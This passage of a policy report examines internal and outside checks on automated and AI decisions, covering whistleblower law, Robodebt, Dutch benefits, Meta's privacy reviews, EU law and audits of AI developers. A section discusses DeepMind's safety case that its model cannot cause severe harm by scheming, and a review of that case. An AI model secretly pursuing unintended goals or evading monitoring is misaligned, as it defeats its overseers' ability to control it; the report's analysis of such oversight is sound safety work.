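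Dissent looks like a weak check at OpenAI by either side's account. The company decided which conversations were permissible, investigated the suspected violations and imposed the penalty, and its staff must guess at the details. Employees who want to keep their jobs may therefore avoid even conversations that the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues believe this is already happening. A confidential survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence on that point than either side's statements.

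The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would be useful whoever is right, because the company could then enforce them without seeming to have invented them afterwards. Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared and with whom. They also asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

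### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law's main protection applies to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

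Such an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the state's frontier AI law. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

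Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to the text published by FindLaw. That list does not include METR or Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer at the time, so the law would probably not protect a researcher who took a concern to either of them, even if the concern was correct.

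Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). The California Legislature set a lower standard of good-faith belief for using this channel, and allowed courts to award attorney's fees to employees who win a retaliation case.

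Such a channel could have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about testing, because directors would eventually have heard about the warning. But a six-week round of testing could end before the quarterly summary reached the directors. SB 53 also requires a company to report its response, but doesn't require the response to be a good one. As far as the published accounts show, the executives ignored the two employees but didn't punish them, and a ban on retaliation does little to stop executives from ignoring a warning.

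Whoever receives a report outside the company has to be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the attorney general's office may have to judge whether a model escaped its developer's control, and that the office planned to hire an AI expert. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for leaving out catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity.

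The protection also depends on where someone works. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protection covers only people with employment contracts under California law. Among them, existing whistleblower rules protect any employee who reports a developer's violation of the act, including those with no safety duties. SB 53 does not protect an insurance employee who discovers that a claims program is wrong 2 percent of the time, because the insurer isn't a frontier developer and the errors are unlikely to amount to a catastrophe. That employee would have to rely on more general whistleblower law, which usually requires a suspected legal violation.

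### Auditors and directors

Internal auditors have better protection than most employees because they answer to the board, but executives still try to influence them. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 North American chief audit executives for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half said someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and almost half said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. These figures cover attempts over whole careers and don't show how often the auditors gave in.

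Executives in Workiva's survey reported audits that found AI errors, but only after the errors had reached the board or people outside the company. These audits also suggest that some directors have been relying on papers containing AI mistakes.

The accounting firm EY found that 48 percent of the Fortune 100 companies it examined in 2025 mentioned AI risk when describing their boards' oversight in public filings, up from 16 percent a year earlier. A company can add this disclosure without its directors asking any more questions about AI.

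Even an attentive board depends on what managers choose to measure. When the benefits agency in the earlier example removed its caseworkers, a board that saw only recorded errors would have thought the change was a success. It could have found out about the unrecorded errors by asking internal audit to recheck a random sample of refusals and report directly to the board.

When current and former staff called for whistleblower protection in 2024, OpenAI cited its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's Safety and Security Committee as safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked in September about that committee and about OpenAI's decision to deploy Astra despite acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt about the committee by disclosing whether it received the two employees'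 warnings before the breach and what it did about them.

### What made a check harder to remove

Robodebt is the closest thing to a comparison of two checks. The social services department's own lawyers and the Solicitor-General reached the same answer, but officials buried the lawyers' advice and acted on the Solicitor-General's. The most obvious difference is that the Solicitor-General was outside the departments that wanted the savings. But the Solicitor-General's opinion also arrived during a court case, so independence may not be the only reason officials acted on it. Meta's chief executive can't remove the company's privacy officer, but a separate reporting line doesn't help when the person at the end of it agrees with the decision.

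Access to raw outcomes would help with that problem because it gives people something to rely on besides the leader's belief. A privacy officer could change their mind after seeing what share of serious risks the automated process missed. A validator who has only the developer's summary can check the reasoning but will miss any fault it leaves out.

A duty to record disagreement seems to be a weak check on decisions. The Australian and Dutch warnings and the OpenAI emails were all in writing, and none of them changed the decision at the time. OpenAI's executives even gave a reason for going ahead. Investigators and journalists later used the documents to establish what leaders had known, so a written record mainly helps to hold people accountable after the harm. It could prevent harm if leaders expected somebody with power over them to read it soon, so a rule that sends every overruled objection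 to the board within a week would probably prevent more harm than one that only keeps objections on file.

Of the conditions that keep a check working, an outside body's demand for it has the best evidence. A federal order kept Meta from abolishing its privacy reviews, though not from automating them. An outside demand can also secure the other conditions, as that order did by placing the privacy officers under a board committee. It does much less to ensure that the check is done well. Cigna's rules required a doctor to evaluate medical need, but its doctors signed denials in about a second each.

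These are only a handful of cases, and the conditions often occur together. US banks may soon provide a better test. They built their validation teams when examiners could criticize them for falling short of the 2011 guidance, but since April 2026 they have risked much less by ignoring its replacement. If large banks now shrink those teams, outside pressure was probably keeping many of the validators in their jobs. If not, executives must think the validators are worth paying for.

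## Checks outside the organization: which ones forced a correction

Bank examiners are one of many outside checks. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, members of parliament, journalists, unions, regulators and outside auditors also examined the organizations described in earlier sections. Many noticed that something was wrong, but far fewer made leaders change a whole system rather than a single decision.

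| Case | Outside check | Information it had | Could leaders ignore it? | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Appeals tribunal | One recipient's debt at a time | Yes, by correcting only that debt | Never stopped the scheme | Individual debts |
| Robodebt | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Conflicting legal advice | Yes | 21 months from launch to report | Nothing about averaging |
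| Robodebt | Federal Court | The legal case against averaging | No | Over four years from launch | Averaging ended, and refunds followed |
| Robodebt | Royal Commission | Evidence it could compel | Its recommendations, yes | Eight years from launch | New documents led to a second settlement |
| Dutch benefits | National Ombudsman | The treatment of 232 families | Yes | Three years after payments stopped | Little at first |
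| Dutch benefits | Council of State | Individual appeals | No | About ten years | It ended the strict reading it had long upheld |
| Dutch benefits | Members of parliament and the press | Parents' accounts and ministers' answers | For a while | Five years after payments stopped | Compensation, then an inquiry |
| Dutch benefits | Data protection authority | The tax authority's records | No | Seven years after the model started | Fines, after the model was out of use |
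| Commonwealth Bank | Union and Fair Work Commission | Staff's knowledge of call volumes | Not easily | About four weeks | 45 people could keep their jobs |
| Cigna | Federal court in California | Evidence from both sides | No | Trial set for November 2027 | No final ruling yet |
| Meta | Federal order and outside assessor | Records of privacy decisions | Not the duty to review | In force since 2020 | Reviews continue, with more automation |

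The people who had the evidence often lacked the power to act on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had seen the legal arguments against Robodebt's income averaging but could only publish a report. The Federal Court could declare that averaged income didn't prove a debt, and the government could not ignore that ruling.

Delay matters because errors accumulate. If a program makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year, there are about 1,500 people to compensate when it is corrected after four weeks and 80,000 when it is corrected after four years.

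Journalists can't order a correction, so their effect depends on who acts on their reporting. Dutch reporters had allies in parliament who could question ministers. Patients sued Cigna after reporters described its batch denials. The reports on Amazon's outages led to no comparable proceeding, and the public still can't tell whether AI caused a wider pattern of incidents.

Parliaments have more power, but their members must be willing to use it. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes how the Dutch cabinet routinely refused members' requests for information on the ground that it contained "personal opinions on policy". Parliament itself had also unanimously passed a tougher law on benefit fraud in 2013, within six months of debating the Bulgarian gang. When the state secretary for finance warned that rigid rules could hurt innocent people, most members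 asked for stricter ones.

### Why a successful appeal can change so little

An appeal usually decides whether one decision was right. An agency that loses can correct that decision and keep making others the same way, as Australia's human services department did. Continuing can save the agency a lot of money.

Suppose an agency has raised *N* unlawful debts of equal size *d*, and one person takes theirs to court. If the agency gives in, it loses *d*. If it fights and loses, the ruling applies to everyone and it loses *N* × *d*. With a probability *q* of losing, giving in is cheaper whenever:

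*d* < *q* × *N* × *d*, so *q* > 1/*N*

With 100,000 debts, the agency should give in if it has more than a one in 100,000 chance of losing. Legal fees make giving in more attractive. This assumes that the agency cares only about money and that nobody else learns of the concession.

Unpublished rulings, like the tribunal's first-level ones under Robodebt, help keep the number of appeals low. Suppose an agency issues debts to 100,000 people. If 2 percent appeal and all of them win, the agency cancels 2,000 debts and keeps 98,000. If published rulings persuaded 30 percent to appeal and they also won, it would have to cancel 30,000.

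Publishing court rulings only helps if the rulings are good. Bouwmeester writes that the Dutch Council of State consistently overruled lower courts that interpreted the childcare law less strictly. In 2021 the Council's president acknowledged that it had focused too much on legal consistency and failed to do justice to people's circumstances. Norwegian courts made a similar mistake when the country's welfare agency misapplied European rules on benefits for people who traveled abroad, which led to at least 80 wrongful fraud convictions.

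A class action removes much of the incentive to settle quietly, because the agency can't end the case by paying one person, and giving in to the whole class costs about as much as losing. But somebody has to finance the case, and the class members have to share a problem that a court can decide for all of them at once.

### The union's route at Commonwealth Bank

The bank's staff already had evidence that calls were rising, and their union could take it to someone outside the bank. Australian workplace agreements must require employers to consult staff about major changes and include a procedure for settling disputes through the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, or another independent person. The commission can hold hearings and require documents, but it can impose a decision only if the agreement or the law allows it to.

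Challenging the consultation probably made the union's task easier, because the union didn't have to show that the bot was inaccurate or that cutting 45 jobs was a bad business decision. The bank had justified the cuts by a fall in calls, so it would have struggled to explain to a tribunal why it wouldn't share the call figures.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that the commission had scheduled another hearing for 25 August. The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. The approaching hearing may have pushed it to act, but its own review and the bad publicity could have been enough. The bank conceded without a ruling, much as the Australian government tried to do in the first Robodebt court case, but the bank's concession covered all 45 people.

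A union can force a correction only when the problem affects its members. If the bot had given customers wrong answers without threatening any jobs, the union would have had less reason to intervene and probably no grounds for a dispute. The risk staff Meta dismissed in the US had no similar way to challenge the decision, since US law gives most office workers no right to be consulted about such a change.

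### What Meta's federal order and European rules require

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to record the decision from each pre-launch privacy review, and to write a detailed report if the risk is material. The order's examples of material risk include products directed to minors and products that use health, financial or biometric information.

The order doesn't require a person to conduct these reviews. It is more specific about outside app developers, whose compliance Meta must monitor with measures that include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". Meta must also adjust its privacy program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". An automated review could therefore comply if it assessed the risks properly. Protti writes that people still make the rules for how Meta uses and oversees AI in risk review, which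 the order seems to allow.

The order limits how Meta can treat products it calls low-risk. A new feature aimed at teenagers would probably need the detailed report even if Meta's questionnaire rated it low-risk. AI could still help write that report.

Meta picks and hires the outside assessor who audits its privacy program every two years, but the independent privacy committee on its board and an FTC official must approve the choice. Meta can't remove the assessor without the committee's consent. The assessor receives a list of all privacy decisions each quarter, meets the committee without management present, and may not base any finding mainly on management's assertions. With this access, the assessor could recheck a random sample of the automated decisions and estimate how many serious risks they missed.

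Enforcement has been much weaker than the order itself. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order and proposed tighter terms. One would have barred Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. The assessor, who already audited the program periodically, could then have blocked launches. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the action a "political stunt" and denied any violation.

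More than three years later, the FTC and Meta still disagree about who has the authority to decide their dispute. Swift's *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the FTC maintained it could change the order, and its incoming chair agreed, but sanctions might still be years away. That October, 36 groups complained in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) that the FTC had put the proceedings on hold. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over the settlement.

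European law limits automation more directly, but mostly when users appeal moderation decisions. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly. Meta can automate the removal of a post. But if a user complains that a removal or account suspension was wrong, the act prohibits Meta from deciding the complaint solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decision.

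The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for an annual independent audit. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires an impact assessment when a company plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The company must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. Neither law requires a person to write the assessment, and the officer can't veto the launch.

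### Whether a nominal reviewer satisfies European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

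Under guidance that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if a caseworker just clicks "approve" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, signing 50 denials in ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor described, would not count as human involvement.

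In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for an organization to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and a person at another company follow it.

The main weakness of Article 22 is that violations are hard to prove, because someone who gets a refusal letter signed by a caseworker can't tell whether the caseworker spent ten minutes on the file or one second. It also does little about a harsh rule that a person applies conscientiously. Dutch caseworkers reviewed the files that the risk model selected, so Article 22 probably wouldn't have saved a parent from repaying €10,000 over a small mistake. It also doesn't cover Meta's approval of a new feature, because that isn't a decision about a particular person.

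Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

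These duties don't apply yet. The EU moved the start date for high-risk uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start in 2028.

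A reviewer without authority or training would clearly not satisfy the AI Act. The act is less clear about a trained caseworker with full authority who has 89 claims to close by the end of the day, because it sets no minimum time per file or minimum share of errors to catch. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the reviewer has no time to do it. Gaube and colleagues would judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. An agency could provide evidence of this by planting errors and counting how many its caseworkers find.

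The two laws also cover different systems. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the AI Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, while Article 22 applies however simple the automation is.

### Outside assessment of AI developers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human saboteur and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini didn't meet these requirements. The claim about stealth assumed that people working under default controls can't cause severe harm.

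*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had asserted this belief without demonstrating it. It described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples. They called the claim "an intuitive analogy" and offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

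The two counterexamples, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, are weaker than the main criticism. Both incidents were accidental, and it may be harder to cause such damage on purpose without arousing suspicion. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, although the CrowdStrike losses exceeded it. But DeepMind still needed evidence that its ordinary controls would stop a harmful change, and these objections don't provide any.

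DeepMind did not pick these reviewers, who came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had little contact with the company and relied on what it had published, so they couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" could extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The review also came late, in April 2026, about a year after the model's release. Google introduced Gemini 4 that October.

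METR had much better access at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a review that month, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

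Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's outside check may have led Anthropic to change its position, but it isn't clear how much influence it had, because Anthropic said it based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

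METR had access only because Anthropic granted it. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders to rely on METR's judgment.

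Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If these audits work like ordinary financial audits, the developers will pick and pay their auditors. How well the audits work as an outside check will then depend largely on who can reject an unsuitable auditor and how much of the results the state can see.

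*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will therefore choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards are settled. The commitments are also voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen if a company hired a weak auditor or ignored a critical report.

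### Objections to outside checks

Outside checks are often slow. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices, including after that scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. But Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts in about four weeks, when a union had evidence, a tribunal and a hearing date. People who challenge a government or a large company seldom have all three so early.

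Most outside checks also happen after the harm. One solution is to require approval in advance, as Utah does before an AI can prescribe acne treatments with less review. But when the AI is good, this makes patients wait for a better service. Supporters of later checks can cite Bovens's argument that leaders behave more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. The evidence here for that effect is mixed. Meta agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019 and still dismissed risk reviewers six years later, although it kept the reviews.

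Meta's assessor identified several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program, according to the FTC, even though an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. Meta objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement, but the finding suggests that a company's chosen auditor can be critical when a regulator approves the appointment and reads the report. Independent funding doesn't fully protect a review from influence. The human services department didn't pay the Commonwealth Ombudsman, but its employees contributed a good deal to the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

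Organizations can also withhold or misrepresent information. The best remedy is the power to compel disclosure, which the Robodebt Royal Commission had. Publication would help where nobody has that power. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that regulators should require companies to publish their risk assessments so that independent experts can examine them. Some details would help hackers or competitors, but a company could avoid revealing how its products work and still publish how many launches its reviewers delayed and how many serious risks its audits found.

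Adding more outside checks can do harm. Bouwmeester cites research by Fagan which found that policy disasters can become more likely when too many bodies can block decisions. One possible reason is that these bodies can also block corrections, as a Dutch ministry did in 2015 when it refused to soften the all-or-nothing repayment rule.
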